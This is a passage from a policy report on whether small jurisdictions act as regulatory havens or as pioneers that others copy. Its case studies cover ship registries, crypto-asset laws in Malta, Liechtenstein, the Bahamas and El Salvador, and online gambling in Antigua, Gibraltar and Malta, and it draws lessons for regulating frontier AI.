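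Panama's recent history fits her account. Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, reported that Panama was on the Paris MoU's grey list, between white and black. According to The Maritime Executive, a trade magazine, Panama then regained white-list status by screening new ships more strictly, improving its own inspections and targeting high-risk vessels before they reached Paris MoU ports. It lost about 5% of its tonnage over the same period. Port pressure was probably not the only cause, because Panama was also removing ships that evaded sanctions on Iran, which a senior American shipping official praised. Targeting ships on their way to Europe could also improve Panama's score there without making the rest of its fleet much safer.

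ICS, the shipowners' international trade association, shares DeSombre's view of port inspections and credits them with much of the improvement in open registries since the 1990s. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that none of the five largest open registries had more than one negative mark on the 19 criteria in ICS's latest annual assessment. ICS has an interest in defending the flags its members use, but its criteria include inspection statistics that port authorities collect.

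Pressure from ports works only on ships that call there and on defects that inspectors look for. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships increasingly pass through its members' waters without stopping. Watterson, Osborne and Grant, in *Open registries as an enabler of maritime sanctions evasion*, found that ships evading sanctions mostly fly the flags of open registries, which generally lack adequate means of detecting them. A registry whose ships do well on fire safety can therefore still do badly at detecting sanctions evasion.

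The shipping record suggests that a small jurisdiction with lax rules for frontier AI does less damage if large markets inspect the models that reach them, wherever those models are registered. But shipping is a mature industry, where port inspectors apply detailed treaties that most countries have accepted and can see defects such as a fire door that doesn't close. Regulators have no comparable agreement on which test results should keep an AI model off the market, and a model can reach users without passing through anything like a port.

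### How often small states speak and propose

Small states influence firms directly through tax codes and registries, but in international organisations they have to persuade other governments, and most say little. Political scientists who counted speeches in 520 international negotiations found that powerful states and states with broad interests spoke most. Small states without the support of a regional group or an effective government at home gained least from their equal right to speak.

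The main obstacle for small states seems to be a shortage of staff. Their diplomats told the researchers that instructions from their capitals sometimes arrived too late, or that their governments had not formed a position. By one estimate, a country needs about 15 delegates to participate properly in UN climate talks, and many send fewer. Small states do better when they choose a few subjects, start early and chair meetings. A small government that cared about AI safety might therefore need to neglect several other subjects.

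Counts of speeches may understate what small states achieve before a debate begins. Sabrina Arias, a political scientist at Lehigh University, compiled 21,159 entries on UN ambassadors and their deputies from 1946 to 2018. Lehigh University's *The Power of Persistence* reports her findings that small states keep their ambassadors in place much longer than large ones and that experienced ambassadors are better at getting subjects onto the agenda. Nauru has one ambassador and a secretary at the UN. The United States has about 200 staff there, but its diplomats typically leave after two to four years. Arias found that ambassadors were most effective with five to eight years in the post and less so after that.

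To test whether experience itself makes a difference, Arias looked at ambassadors who died unexpectedly in office. When a novice replaced an experienced ambassador, the country became less active in setting the agenda. This is better evidence of cause than a comparison between countries, where long service might only be a sign that a government cares about the UN. A sudden death is unlikely to coincide with a change in the government's priorities. Arias also found a similar pattern at the World Trade Organization and its predecessor.

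Getting a subject onto the agenda does not ensure that a country's preferred text is adopted. *Bargaining power in informal decision-making*, a statistical case study of one EU directive on air quality, found that larger countries put forward more positions, and that the number of countries behind a position helped explain whether it entered the law. If this holds elsewhere, a small state should focus on finding allies, though one directive is weak evidence for a general rule.

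Success in negotiations is also hard to measure. *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations* compared each country's original position on eight issues with the state of the talks, and gave more weight to the issues the country cared about. By this measure, a country that wanted what most others already wanted would count as successful even if it had no influence on the talks.

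### Whether the first adopter's size predicts copying

Research on policy diffusion, the spread of laws from one government to another, comes closest to testing whether other governments follow a small pioneer. Much of it concerns American states and cities. Jack Walker compared the spread of 88 programmes in *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969) and found that larger and richer states generally adopted new programmes sooner. Small, poor pioneers are therefore fairly rare, which makes it hard to estimate how often others copy them.

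Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied anti-smoking rules in 675 American cities in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008). They found that cities tended to imitate larger neighbours, and that small cities did so more than large ones. This is discouraging for a small pioneer, but they measured only imitation of larger neighbours, so they could not detect a large city copying a small one. Cities in one country also share a language, a constitution and national media, so a law from Malta or Singapore would face more barriers to being copied abroad.

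The tax-haven data suggest that even a profitable policy may stop spreading. Dharmapala and Hines used a list of 41 havens from the early 1980s. A guide published in 2002 still included all 41, with no significant additions. Yet haven economies grew by 3.3% a year per head between 1982 and 1999, compared with 1.4% for the world. Badly governed countries may have seen that the policy would not work for them, and large ones had more revenue to lose. A rule that suits a rich, well-run microstate may likewise have few potential imitators, even if it works well there.

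Such lists don't show whether one haven copied another. The second registries that DeSombre describes are better evidence of influence, because traditional maritime states set them up in response to competition from open registries. In that case, larger states followed smaller ones by loosening their own rules.

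## Crypto-asset law in five small jurisdictions

Compared with the American diffusion studies, crypto-asset laws are a more direct test of whether large jurisdictions copy small ones. Crypto-assets are digital tokens, such as bitcoin, tracked on a ledger shared among many computers instead of in a bank's records. Gibraltar (2018), Malta (2018), Liechtenstein (2020), the Bahamas (2020) and El Salvador (2021) brought in early laws on them. El Salvador is the largest of the five, with about six million people, and Gibraltar and Liechtenstein have about 40,000 each.

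The European Commission proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) later, in September 2020, so it is possible to check whether the EU borrowed anything from the earlier laws. MiCA has applied in full since 30 December 2024. Bermuda, Estonia, Singapore and Wyoming also legislated early, so the five cases here can't show how often pioneers succeed, though they can show why particular laws succeeded or failed.

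### General principles in Gibraltar and property law in Liechtenstein

Since January 2018 Gibraltar, a British territory, has required a licence from any business that uses a distributed ledger to store or transmit other people's assets. It gave firms nine principles rather than a detailed rulebook, such as acting honestly, protecting customers' assets and preventing financial crime. The regulator decides what each principle requires of a particular firm. A small legislature therefore doesn't have to amend the law whenever a new product appears, but the regulator needs staff who understand every business it licenses. A frontier AI law written this way would need experts whom few small governments employ.

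Gibraltar licensed some well-known companies, including the Mexican exchange Bitso. Larger jurisdictions didn't adopt its approach, and the EU's MiCA is a long, detailed rulebook. Gibraltar also left the EU with the United Kingdom in 2020, so its firms could not later use a local licence to serve the whole EU.

Liechtenstein's law instead addressed what the buyer of a token owns. Under its Token and Trusted Technology Service Provider Act, a token is a container that can hold a right, such as ownership of a painting or a claim to repayment of a loan. Whoever validly acquires the token acquires the right inside it. A bitcoin is an empty container because it gives its owner no claim on anyone. The model could fail if someone sold the token to one buyer and handed the painting to another. The act therefore created the role of "physical validator", a business that vouches for the link between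 the token and the object.

Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose Liechtenstein chapter comes from a local law firm, counts 29 businesses registered under the act in November 2025. Liechtenstein belongs to the European Economic Area, so MiCA applies there and has replaced most of the act's supervisory rules. Since July 2026 businesses have been able to use the act only for services involving assets outside MiCA, such as NFTs (unique tokens, often linked to digital art). MiCA lets each country decide what a token is in private law, so the container model, the most original part of Liechtenstein's law, survives there but never became part of EU law. The law firm believes that the regulator's early experience still attracts business, but it advises such businesses and so has an interest in that view.

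### Malta's "Blockchain Island"

Malta was more ambitious. Joseph Muscat, then prime minister, promoted the country as the "Blockchain Island", and parliament passed three laws in 2018. One set up an authority to certify blockchain technology, and the authority later offered to certify AI systems too. The most important, the Virtual Financial Assets Act, required licences for crypto exchanges, brokers, portfolio managers and firms that hold crypto-assets for customers.

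Applicants had to go through an approved agent, who checked whether a firm's owners and managers were honest and competent before the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) considered the application. The agent also had to monitor the firm afterwards. This saved the regulator work but meant agents were vetting their own clients. The MFSA's *The Nature and Art of Financial Supervision Volume II* (2020) reports that inspections of agents found weak checks on clients' competence and the sources of their wealth. Some agents also had employees doing several jobs, which risked conflicts of interest. A small AI regulator that relied on private evaluators could have the same problems.

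The licence was demanding, since auditors had to examine providers' blockchain technology and providers had to keep a log of their activity in Malta. Anyone offering a new token to the public had to register a white paper, a document describing the project and its issuer. The fees were modest. *Islands unchained* (Biedermann and Moncada, 2024) puts them at a minimum of €6,000 for the licence and probably more than €5,500 a year after that.

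Firms already operating in or from Malta could continue without a licence for a year if they notified the regulator. Those that then applied for a licence could keep operating while they waited for a decision. The MFSA's *The Nature and Art of Financial Supervision Volume VIII* (2023) and the 2020 volume report what happened to the firms that gave notice.

| What the firms did | Number |
|---|---|
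| Notified the regulator by November 2018 | 180 |
| Declared by October 2019 that they had stopped | 89 |
| Did nothing, and received a public warning | 57 |
| Sent a letter of intent to seek a licence | 34 |
| Submitted an application after sending the letter | 23 |

MaltaToday's *Malta's cryptocurrency flop* reported that about 70% of firms had given up. It based this on 83 firms, the 57 that were silent and the 26 that were seeking a licence, and left out the 89 that had formally withdrawn. With those included, 146 of the 180 firms (81%) gave up by the deadline, and 157 (87%) never submitted an application.

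Malta still had not licensed any providers by spring 2020, partly because most applicants sent in incomplete files. By early May, the MFSA had only four complete applications. It had issued one licence by December 2020 and 15 by June 2023, by which time holders had surrendered three of them.

Binance, the largest crypto exchange, announced a move to Malta in 2018 and became the campaign's best-known name. According to MaltaToday, it never applied for a licence and set up only back-office work on the island. The Shift News, a Maltese news site, writes that Binance used Malta's lack of oversight to process billions. The two accounts differ on how much business Binance did there, but Malta did not license it in either account.

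Firms told the MFSA that the rules were too strict and onerous. Lovin Malta's *Malta Has Yet To License A Single Crypto Company* quotes another explanation from Leon Siegmund, a board member of the Malta Blockchain Association, who said the licence was too expensive for a small market as long as firms couldn't use it in other EU countries. This is what the market-size theory predicts for a country of about half a million people. The collapse in crypto prices during 2018 probably contributed too, and some of the 89 firms that withdrew might have closed under any law.

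The Shift News argues that companies exploited the unregulated period and then left, while the MFSA says that its standards kept out firms that weren't serious. Both accounts are plausible, because Malta was permissive during the transition and strict afterwards. Malta was at most a brief haven, and an unusual one, since most European countries then had few crypto rules to escape from.

Malta's reputation suffered again in June 2021, when the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, put the country on its "grey list" for closer monitoring. The FATF removed it a year later. Biedermann and Moncada attribute the listing to a corruption case involving senior politicians, not to the crypto law. The FATF's published demands also suggest that crypto wasn't the cause, since they concerned inaccurate records of who owned Maltese companies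 and weak use of financial intelligence against tax crime. But the listing came just as the MFSA was issuing most of its first licences, and foreign banks tend to be warier of companies from grey-listed countries. A scandal in an unrelated part of government could likewise damage trust in a small state's AI certificates.

### Did Malta's law shape MiCA?

Biedermann and Moncada conclude that Malta became a "role model" for the EU and that the foundation of MiCA's supervisory system "is found in Malta". If they are right, a country of half a million people shaped the law of a market of 450 million.

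They compared the Maltese act with three EU laws against money laundering and with the Commission's 2020 proposal for MiCA. They used software to count the most frequent words in the texts, and from these counts drew up 14 keywords for the EU texts and 22 for the Maltese ones. They then read the texts and labelled 458 passages by hand. They tested whether Malta's law complied with EU rules on money laundering and whether it was "competitive", meaning attractive to businesses. They did not directly test whether the Commission had copied Malta.

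Their case for Maltese influence rests mainly on two similarities. Both texts require white papers, and both, in their reading, have a central authority grant licences and collect fees. They believe the EU's authority is the European Banking Authority. But crypto service providers apply to national regulators, as Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations* explains, so the second similarity is largely a mistake. Even if it were correct, it would prove little, because a single authority grants licences in many areas of financial law.

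The white-paper rules are better evidence of Malta's influence, but their similarity more likely comes from a common source. When the MFSA compared its own rules with the MiCA proposal in 2020, it found both "largely based on" MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. Malta's white-paper rules also mirrored the EU's rules on prospectuses, the documents that companies publish before selling shares. Crypto projects had also been publishing white papers for years before anyone regulated them. Malta seems to have based its rules on EU law and industry practice, and the Commission did much the same two years later.

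Few of Malta's own inventions appear in MiCA. Some should have survived if the Commission had worked from the Maltese text, much as several American states kept California's figure of 50 deaths. MiCA has no approved agents or compulsory audits of blockchain technology. Most issuers only have to notify the regulator of a white paper, whereas Malta required them to register it first. The MFSA also found the Commission's proposal less prescriptive than its own rules on how providers organise and govern themselves.

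The study also lacks a comparison group. France's own 2019 crypto law let issuers ask the regulator to approve their white papers, and a search for similar keywords in that law might have found just as much "French influence". Biedermann and Moncada acknowledge that their design was partly subjective, which makes the work hard to repeat.

Malta may still have affected some details. Maltese officials took part in the negotiations, and the MFSA said it was helping the finance ministry to contribute what the country had learned. Early drafts or interviews with Commission staff could show whether this made a difference. On the published evidence, Malta anticipated MiCA but probably didn't shape it much, and the EU would very likely have adopted a similar regulation without the Maltese law.

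### How MiCA revived Malta as a crypto centre

MiCA removed the disadvantage that Siegmund complained about. A provider licensed in one member state can now serve customers in all of them, so a Maltese licence is worth about as much as a German one. Malta already had trained supervisors and similar rules, which helped it process applications quickly. The companies it now supervises include two large exchanges, Gemini and Crypto.com, which already had a licence under the 2018 act.

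Malta's fast licensing worried other regulators. *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process*, an article on the crypto trade site CoinGeek, describes a June 2025 Reuters report in which a senior official asked how such a small country could approve so many licences so quickly and still check applicants properly. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's securities regulator, had already begun a review, and it published the results that July.

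The reviewers examined how Malta had licensed one unnamed provider. They found that Malta fully met expectations on staff and resources and largely met them on supervision, but only partially met them on licensing, BusinessNow.mt reports. Several important problems were unresolved when Malta granted the licence. According to Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation*, the reviewers could not see why the MFSA hadn't used the application process to make the firm correct key deficiencies first.

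In its response, the MFSA (2025) emphasised the favourable grades, said it was largely meeting expectations overall, and described its 2018 framework as "similar to MiCA". The review weakens the assumption that a small regulator fails mainly because it lacks staff, since Malta had enough people and still licensed a firm too early. But it covered only one licence in one country, so it can't show that Malta was laxer than France or Germany.

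Malta has an incentive to license firms quickly, because it gains jobs and fees from each one, while most of the customers who would lose money in a collapse live elsewhere. MiCA made the written rules almost identical across the EU, so member states that want to attract firms now compete mainly on how they apply them. For frontier AI, the EU avoided this problem by giving enforcement to the Commission.

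It may now do something similar for crypto. In December 2025 the Commission proposed giving ESMA direct oversight of crypto providers, a plan that ESMA (2025) welcomed. D'Amore (2026) writes in *ESMA's push for direct control on crypto* that the French, Italian and Austrian regulators had campaigned for the change. D'Amore, who runs the Maltese office of Blockchain.com, thinks they were protecting their own share of the market more than investors. Malta has fought the plan openly, as Bloomberg Government's *'Blockchain Island' Faces Off Against EU Over Crypto Regulation* (2026) reports. The MFSA argues in *Fixing European Oversight* that bringing national supervisors' methods closer together would work better than moving their powers to ESMA in Paris.

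Malta's campaign has not stopped the plan, but EU governments have weakened it. The Council of the EU's *Savings and investments union* (2026) announced the member states' common position on 9 October. Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, explains that ESMA would supervise an estimated ten to fifteen crypto providers under this position, and national regulators could pause most decisions by its new executive board. Larger states also wanted to keep powers, and Germany, for example, will continue to supervise its own stock exchange operator. The European Central Bank wants to go further, with ESMA licensing and penalising every crypto provider in the EU, according to Maldonado (2026), in *El BCE quiere que la ESMA supervise el cripto europeo bajo MiCA* ("The ECB wants ESMA to supervise European crypto under MiCA"). The European Parliament has not yet agreed to a final text, so Malta could still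 keep or lose its largest licence holders.

### The Bahamas and the collapse of FTX

The Bahamas, a microstate of about 400,000 people, passed a law that helped attract FTX, one of the world's largest crypto exchanges, and then had to deal with the exchange's collapse. The Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Act of 2020 required exchanges and token issuers to register with the Securities Commission of The Bahamas. In September 2021 FTX registered a local subsidiary and moved its headquarters there from Hong Kong. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, praised the country for having a comprehensive legal framework for crypto. The law was not the only attraction, since the Bahamas also has no income tax and had looser pandemic travel rules than Hong Kong.

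The case fits the definition of a regulatory haven fairly well. Nearly all of FTX's customers lived abroad, and it offered high-risk derivatives that British regulators, for example, had banned firms from selling to ordinary investors. In November 2022 many customers tried to withdraw their money at once, and FTX couldn't pay them. About $8 billion was missing, largely because FTX had let Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned, use customers' deposits.

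The Bahamian Securities Commission oversaw the subsidiary for 14 months without finding the fraud. This was a failure of supervision rather than of loosely worded law, since the Commission itself said that moving customers' assets without their consent was potentially unlawful. The subsidiary was one of more than a hundred companies in the group, and the company behind the main international exchange was incorporated in Antigua. A small state that licensed one subsidiary of an AI developer might know just as little about what the rest of the company was doing.

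The commission acted quickly once the crisis was public, freezing the subsidiary's assets on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy in the United States. American prosecutors then brought the criminal case, and Bankman-Fried was sentenced to 25 years in prison in 2024. The Bahamas replaced its act with a stricter one, also in 2024.

FTX's customers in Japan fared better than most. Japanese law required its local subsidiary to keep customers' assets separate from its own, and customers could withdraw their money again from February 2023. A strict host country could therefore protect its residents from a failure in a haven, but only because it controlled their assets. A host country might control how its residents use a frontier AI model, but it would have no similar way to protect them if someone abroad used the same model to carry out a cyberattack.

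### El Salvador's Bitcoin law

While Gibraltar, Malta, Liechtenstein and the Bahamas mainly regulated businesses that dealt in crypto-assets, El Salvador tried to change what ordinary people used as money. Its Bitcoin Law, in force from September 2021, made bitcoin legal tender alongside the US dollar and required businesses to accept it. President Nayib Bukele hoped to reach the roughly 70% of Salvadorans without access to traditional financial services, according to RegFollower. The government launched a digital wallet called Chivo and gave each new user $30 in bitcoin.

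The economists Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Diana Van Patten surveyed 1,800 Salvadoran households in person a few months later. They found that most people who downloaded Chivo stopped using it after spending the $30. Only about a fifth of businesses accepted bitcoin, although the law required nearly all of them to. Use then declined further. In surveys by the Central American University in San Salvador, about 12% of people said they had used bitcoin in 2023, and about 8% in 2024.

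The law also made it harder for El Salvador to borrow. In December 2024 the IMF (2024) announced a preliminary agreement on a $1.4 billion loan. The agreement required that businesses could refuse bitcoin, that people paid taxes only in dollars, and that the government limited its bitcoin purchases and gradually withdrew from Chivo. The legislature amended the law on 29 January 2025, with 55 of its 60 members in favour. Vixio's *El Salvador Amends Bitcoin Law, Allowing Merchants To Refuse Bitcoin* reports that the amendment also repealed the state's guarantee to convert bitcoin into dollars on demand.

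Whether bitcoin is still legal tender in El Salvador is disputed. *El Salvador Bitcoin law changes* says that the reform removed bitcoin's designation as "currency", and quotes a newspaper report that the country has abandoned it as legal tender. But Elisa Rosales, a governing-party legislator, said that the amendment would preserve its legal-tender status, according to The Paypers' *El Salvador amends Bitcoin law ahead of important vote*. The practical difference is small now that nobody has to accept bitcoin. The government kept its own bitcoin, which the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, valued at nearly $550 million, or 15% of the country's foreign exchange reserves.

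El Salvador is the only one of the five whose central idea another country clearly adopted. The Central African Republic, which also has fewer than ten million people, made bitcoin legal tender in April 2022 but reversed the decision within about a year. El Salvador's law would count as a success if measured by the number of imitators, although neither country's law made bitcoin a common means of payment.

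### Features that went with copying or with haven status

| Jurisdiction | Adoption elsewhere | Effect on firms |
|---|---|---|
| Gibraltar | No clear case | Licensed a small number of firms |
| Liechtenstein | No clear case | 29 registered businesses by late 2025 |
| Malta, 2018–2024 | MiCA is similar, but copying is doubtful | 180 firms gave notice and most soon left |
| Malta under MiCA | Not applicable, since MiCA is EU law | Large exchanges obtained licences |
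| Bahamas | No clear case | Attracted FTX, which collapsed |
| El Salvador | Central African Republic, briefly | Few businesses accepted bitcoin |

The five cases include only one clear copy, so they can't establish which features make a law spread. They also give little support to the idea that large jurisdictions copy small ones to save work. Malta's law was early, detailed and available in English, but the Commission, which had plenty of staff and a body of financial law to build on, still wrote its own. Governments that lack specialists might be more likely to copy a small state's AI law, but they usually have little influence over frontier developers.

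The pioneers also had little time to influence others. The European Commission proposed MiCA less than two years after Malta's law took effect, and Malta had no licensed providers for most of that time, so it had almost no results to show anyone considering its model. In frontier AI, the EU and several large American states already have laws, so a small jurisdiction that legislates now is too late to go first on most subjects.

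The jurisdictions that became havens had weak checks on the firms that arrived and gave them access to customers abroad. These conditions mattered more than the wording of the rules. FTX could serve foreign customers from the Bahamas, and the MiCA licence gave firms in Malta access to the whole EU market. Malta's own earlier licence was strict on paper from the start. It attracted a few large companies before MiCA applied, including Crypto.com in 2021, but most of the firms that had given notice never applied for it. Malta's experience is discouraging for a small state that hopes to attract AI developers with a respected safety certificate. The certificate would probably need to satisfy a regulator or a large group of customers elsewhere.

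The laws with the least effect depended on people doing something they had no reason to do. Most crypto firms didn't need a costly licence for a market of half a million people, and most Salvadorans didn't need a second currency. El Salvador's case also shows that a lender can undo part of a small state's law, even when the governing party controls nearly every seat in the legislature.

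## Case histories from gambling, data hosting, genetics and space

Online casinos began looking for friendly small jurisdictions in the 1990s, and crypto exchanges later followed their example by moving to Malta and the Bahamas. Gambling havens have existed long enough for large states to find ways to counter them. There is less evidence from data hosting, genetic research and space mining because few firms ever operated under small jurisdictions' laws in those fields.

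### Antigua's casinos and its case against the United States

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean microstate of under 100,000 people, passed a law on free-trade zones in 1994 and used it to license online gambling companies. It wanted jobs that did not depend on tourism. At the industry's peak in 1999, by its government's later account, up to 119 operators employed about 3,000 people. Antigua was a clear case of a regulatory haven, because most of the operators' customers were in the United States, where federal law prohibited the operators from taking bets.

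Although the United States could not close the Antiguan companies, it could prosecute the people who ran them and regulate the banks that moved their money. In 2000 a New York jury convicted Jay Cohen, an American who ran a betting site from Antigua and had returned home to fight the charge. Card companies began refusing gambling payments. By 2003 Antigua had only 28 operators left, with fewer than 500 employees. In 2006 Congress barred gambling businesses from accepting most payments for illegal online bets.

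Antigua took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that year. It challenged three federal anti-racketeering laws that kept its firms out of a market that Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, estimated at $15.5 billion a year. The WTO's appeal judges held in 2005 that the United States had promised to open its market for "other recreational services", which included gambling. A country can break such a promise to protect public morals, and the judges accepted that the American laws did this. But another federal law appeared to let American firms take online bets on horse races, so the United States had not shown that it treated foreign firms equally.

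The two governments then disagreed about how much the ban cost Antigua. The Office of the US Trade Representative (*United States*, 2007) told the arbitrator that the loss was at most $0.5 million a year, and that Antigua's claim of $3.4 billion was nearly four times the size of its economy. The arbitrator settled on $21 million. This was closer to the American figure largely because the arbitrator assumed the United States could have complied by opening only horse-race betting to Antiguan firms.

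Antigua asked to collect the money by suspending American intellectual property rights, which would let it sell American films and music online without paying royalties. The WTO agreed in 2013, but Antigua chose to negotiate instead (Lumsden 2018). The right was probably worth less than it sounds, because copies that were legal in Antigua would still have infringed copyright in most places where people might buy them. A dispute with its most important trading partner could also have cost Antigua far more than $21 million a year.

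Negotiation has not worked either. In a statement published by IP-Watch (2017), Antigua's government said that the American offer was worth less than $2 million and would not have covered the cost of bringing the case. The United States also moved to withdraw its promise on gambling, offering concessions on other services as compensation. China, India, Bangladesh, South Africa and the African Group were among those urging a settlement at a WTO meeting in December 2023 (Antigua.news, 2023). But the United States was still refusing to pay in August 2026 (Wilkinson, 2026, *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming*).

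In 2018 Antigua's ambassador put the accumulated loss at $315 million, or fifteen years at $21 million a year (Jamaica Observer, 2025). More recently, officials have spoken of about $500 million and of leaving the fight to "another generation", according to Caribbean Life's *Antigua says the US will never repay it*. Most American states have meanwhile legalised sports betting, but under their own licences. A small state that won a ruling on frontier AI would have the same difficulty as Antigua if the treaty left it to punish the offender itself.

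### Gibraltar, the Isle of Man and Britain's 2014 law

Havens near Britain had more influence, at first through tax. In 1999 the bookmaker Victor Chandler moved his telephone-betting business from London to Gibraltar, where his customers could avoid Britain's betting duty of about 9%. Larger bookmakers set up offshore operations too. In 2001 Britain abolished the duty on customers and taxed bookmakers' gross profits instead, and the large firms agreed to bring their offshore betting home. This fits the undercutting model well, since a territory of about 30,000 people pushed a country of 59 million to change its tax law. Several of these firms, however, moved their online businesses to Gibraltar later in the decade.

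The Isle of Man passed its online gambling law in 2001 and required operators to protect players' deposits. In 2011, American prosecutors shut down the largest poker sites serving the United States, including PokerStars, licensed in the Isle of Man, and Full Tilt Poker, licensed in Alderney, a Channel Island of about 2,000 people. PokerStars repaid its American players within weeks. Full Tilt owed players around the world about $390 million and had about $60 million in the bank. PokerStars was also richer and better run, so the Isle of Man's law doesn't fully explain the different outcomes, but the comparison shows that small jurisdictions in the same business can differ greatly in strictness.

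Britain originally accepted this system. Under a 2005 act, operators from the European Economic Area, Gibraltar and a few approved places, including Alderney, the Isle of Man and Antigua, could advertise to British customers without a British licence. As more operators moved abroad, Britain's Gambling Commission lost control over most online gambling by British people.

Since November 2014 any operator that serves customers in Britain has needed a British licence, wherever it keeps its staff and computers. A month later Britain began taxing operators on the same basis. Gibraltar's operators challenged the tax, arguing that it restricted their freedom to provide services within the EU. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that Britain and Gibraltar counted as a single member state for this purpose, so the freedom did not apply between them. Wery (2017), in *Jeux en ligne*, thought the ruling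 might drive operators to Malta, but most of the big operators kept large offices in Gibraltar, which still offered low corporate tax and experienced staff.

Licensing by the customer's location therefore took away the benefit of looser rules without making firms move. It also let Britain raise taxes. The duty on online casino games started at 15% in 2014, rose to 21% in 2019 and reached 40% in April 2026. A firm can't avoid the duty by relocating, because it depends on where the customer lives. But the firm can still give up its British licence and serve British customers illegally, and a higher tax makes that more tempting.

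The British licence also gives the regulator power over companies that have little presence in the country. In July 2026 the Maltese arm of Evolution, which supplies casino games to other gambling sites, agreed to pay £4.75 million after a British investigation. *Evolution Pays £4.75M After UKGC AML and Supply Chain Review* (Mitic, 2026) reports that the Gambling Commission found weak controls against money laundering and supply chain failures linked to unlicensed operators. The Malta Gaming Authority's *The MGA publishes its 2025 Annual Report and Financial Statements* records 30 penalties for the whole of 2025, totalling €162,520, less than a thirtieth of what Evolution agreed to pay in Britain. The comparison is rough, since the Maltese regulator also cancelled two licences and shares its work on money laundering with another agency. Still, a customer country with a large market clearly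 has more leverage over a firm than the firm's host country gets from threatening a small fine.

The EU's AI Act follows the same principle, since it covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU.

### Malta's defence of its gambling industry

Malta joined the EU in 2004 and issued detailed rules for online gambling the same year. Operators hoped that a Maltese licence would let them serve the whole EU. But the EU has no equivalent of MiCA for gambling, so other member states never had to accept the licence.

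Malta's gambling industry grew anyway. SBC News' *MGA* (2026) reports that the industry generated €1.42 billion in 2025, or 6.3% of Malta's economy, and that licensed companies directly employed more than 15,000 people there. As other countries have introduced their own licences, Malta has moved towards licensing companies that supply games and software to operators. It had 171 supplier licences in 2025, up from 68 in 2018, while licences for operators dealing directly with players had fallen to 131.

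Many of those operators served Austrians without an Austrian licence. Under Austrian law the resulting contracts are void, so players can sue to recover their losses, and Austrian courts have often ruled for them. EU rules normally require Malta to enforce such judgments. In June 2023 Malta's parliament passed Bill 55, which added Article 56A to the Gaming Act. The article bars lawsuits that challenge the legality of gambling services supplied under a Maltese licence and requires Maltese courts to refuse to enforce foreign judgments from such lawsuits.

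Maltese courts have applied Article 56A repeatedly. In the most recent known case, on 30 January 2026, a court refused to recognise a 2022 judgment from a Viennese court, according to *Maltese Court refuses recognition of Austrian gambling judgment*, by the Maltese law firm Muscat Mizzi. In June 2025 the European Commission opened infringement proceedings against Malta over its refusal of foreign judgments, and also accused it of discouraging foreigners from suing in Maltese courts, as EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Procedure Against Malta for Non-Compliance* (2025) explains. The Malta Gaming Authority replied in its *MGA Statement following Letter of Formal Notice on Article 56A* that the article is not a blanket ban. It argued that EU law already lets a country refuse a judgment that conflicts with its public policy, and that Malta had only confirmed this.

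*Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou* (2026) rejected this defence. An advocate general advises the EU's Court of Justice, but the advice doesn't bind the judges. Emiliou wrote that the public-policy exception is for exceptional judgments, which courts must assess individually, whereas Article 56A bars a whole class of judgments in advance. He conceded that some countries' gambling laws may breach EU rules on free trade in services. But he argued that operators should raise this in those countries' courts, and that Malta could sue the other governments instead of retaliating. He also argued that an industry's importance to a country's economy doesn't justify protecting it from liability abroad.

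The Court of Justice itself decided four related cases in 2026, none of which settled whether Article 56A is legal.

| Date | Case | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| January | Wunner | A player's loss occurs where the player lives, so Austrian law can govern an Austrian's claim for damages |
| 16 April | European Lotto and Betting | A member state may ban games that Malta has licensed and let players reclaim their stakes |
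| 21 May | Mr Green | Courts considering whether to freeze an operator's assets may take Article 56A into account |
| 19 November | Spielerschutz Sigma | The court would not rule on Article 56A because the Austrian lawsuit didn't depend on the answer |

The April judgment most directly weakens the idea behind Malta's licence. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-440/23* (2026), Malta's supervision does not prevent another country from choosing its own level of protection. In Wunner, the player sued the company's directors personally, so moving the company's money to Malta would not necessarily protect them.

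Since the May ruling, Article 56A can work against the firms it protects. An Austrian player had won €62,878 from Mr Green, a Maltese-licensed casino, and wanted to freeze its bank accounts in other countries. Malta Business Weekly's *Gaming industry under growing EU pressure* points out that the existence of Malta's law can now help a creditor get such an order, because it suggests that the debt will be hard to collect.

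The November case came from a company that finances players' lawsuits. It had paid a law firm for advice on Article 56A, lost money when the advice proved wrong, and sued. The Court of Justice of the European Union's German-language press release, *Urteil des Gerichtshofs in der Rechtssache C-683/24* (2026), explains that the law firm's liability depended on whether its opinion had been reasonable at the time, not on whether it was correct. Felix Hohenthanner, an Austrian lawyer, told Goldsmith (2026) that there had been rumours of a case made up to get the question before the court (*Bill 55 debate continues after ECJ sidesteps EU law question*).

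Malta has also used EU procedure to delay Austria's new gambling law. Member states must notify one another of certain draft rules, and a formal objection extends the wait before a draft can be adopted. Tupikova (2026), in *Malta Opinion Delays Austria Gambling Law Into December*, reports that Malta's objection meant Austria could not adopt the law before 7 December and would have to explain its response.

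Malta meets the criteria for a regulatory haven, and so did Gibraltar for much of its history, although low taxes also attracted firms to both. They influenced large states mostly by making bans on online gambling hard to maintain. Germany, for example, replaced its general ban with a licensing system in 2021 to draw players towards approved sites. But the large states kept control of the new rules. Malta later moved to protect its gambling industry, which made up 6% of its economy, from other countries' courts. This is a warning for small states that hope to attract AI developers and regulate them strictly, because a government has a strong reason to protect an industry that large.

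### Data havens on Sealand and in Iceland

Casinos were also among the few customers of HavenCo, a company that tried to host data beyond the reach of any large government. It opened in 2000 on Sealand, a wartime gun platform about seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former army officer, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it independent. No state recognises Sealand, so it falls outside this report's definition of a small jurisdiction, but it is a useful extreme case because a host there had almost no law to obey.

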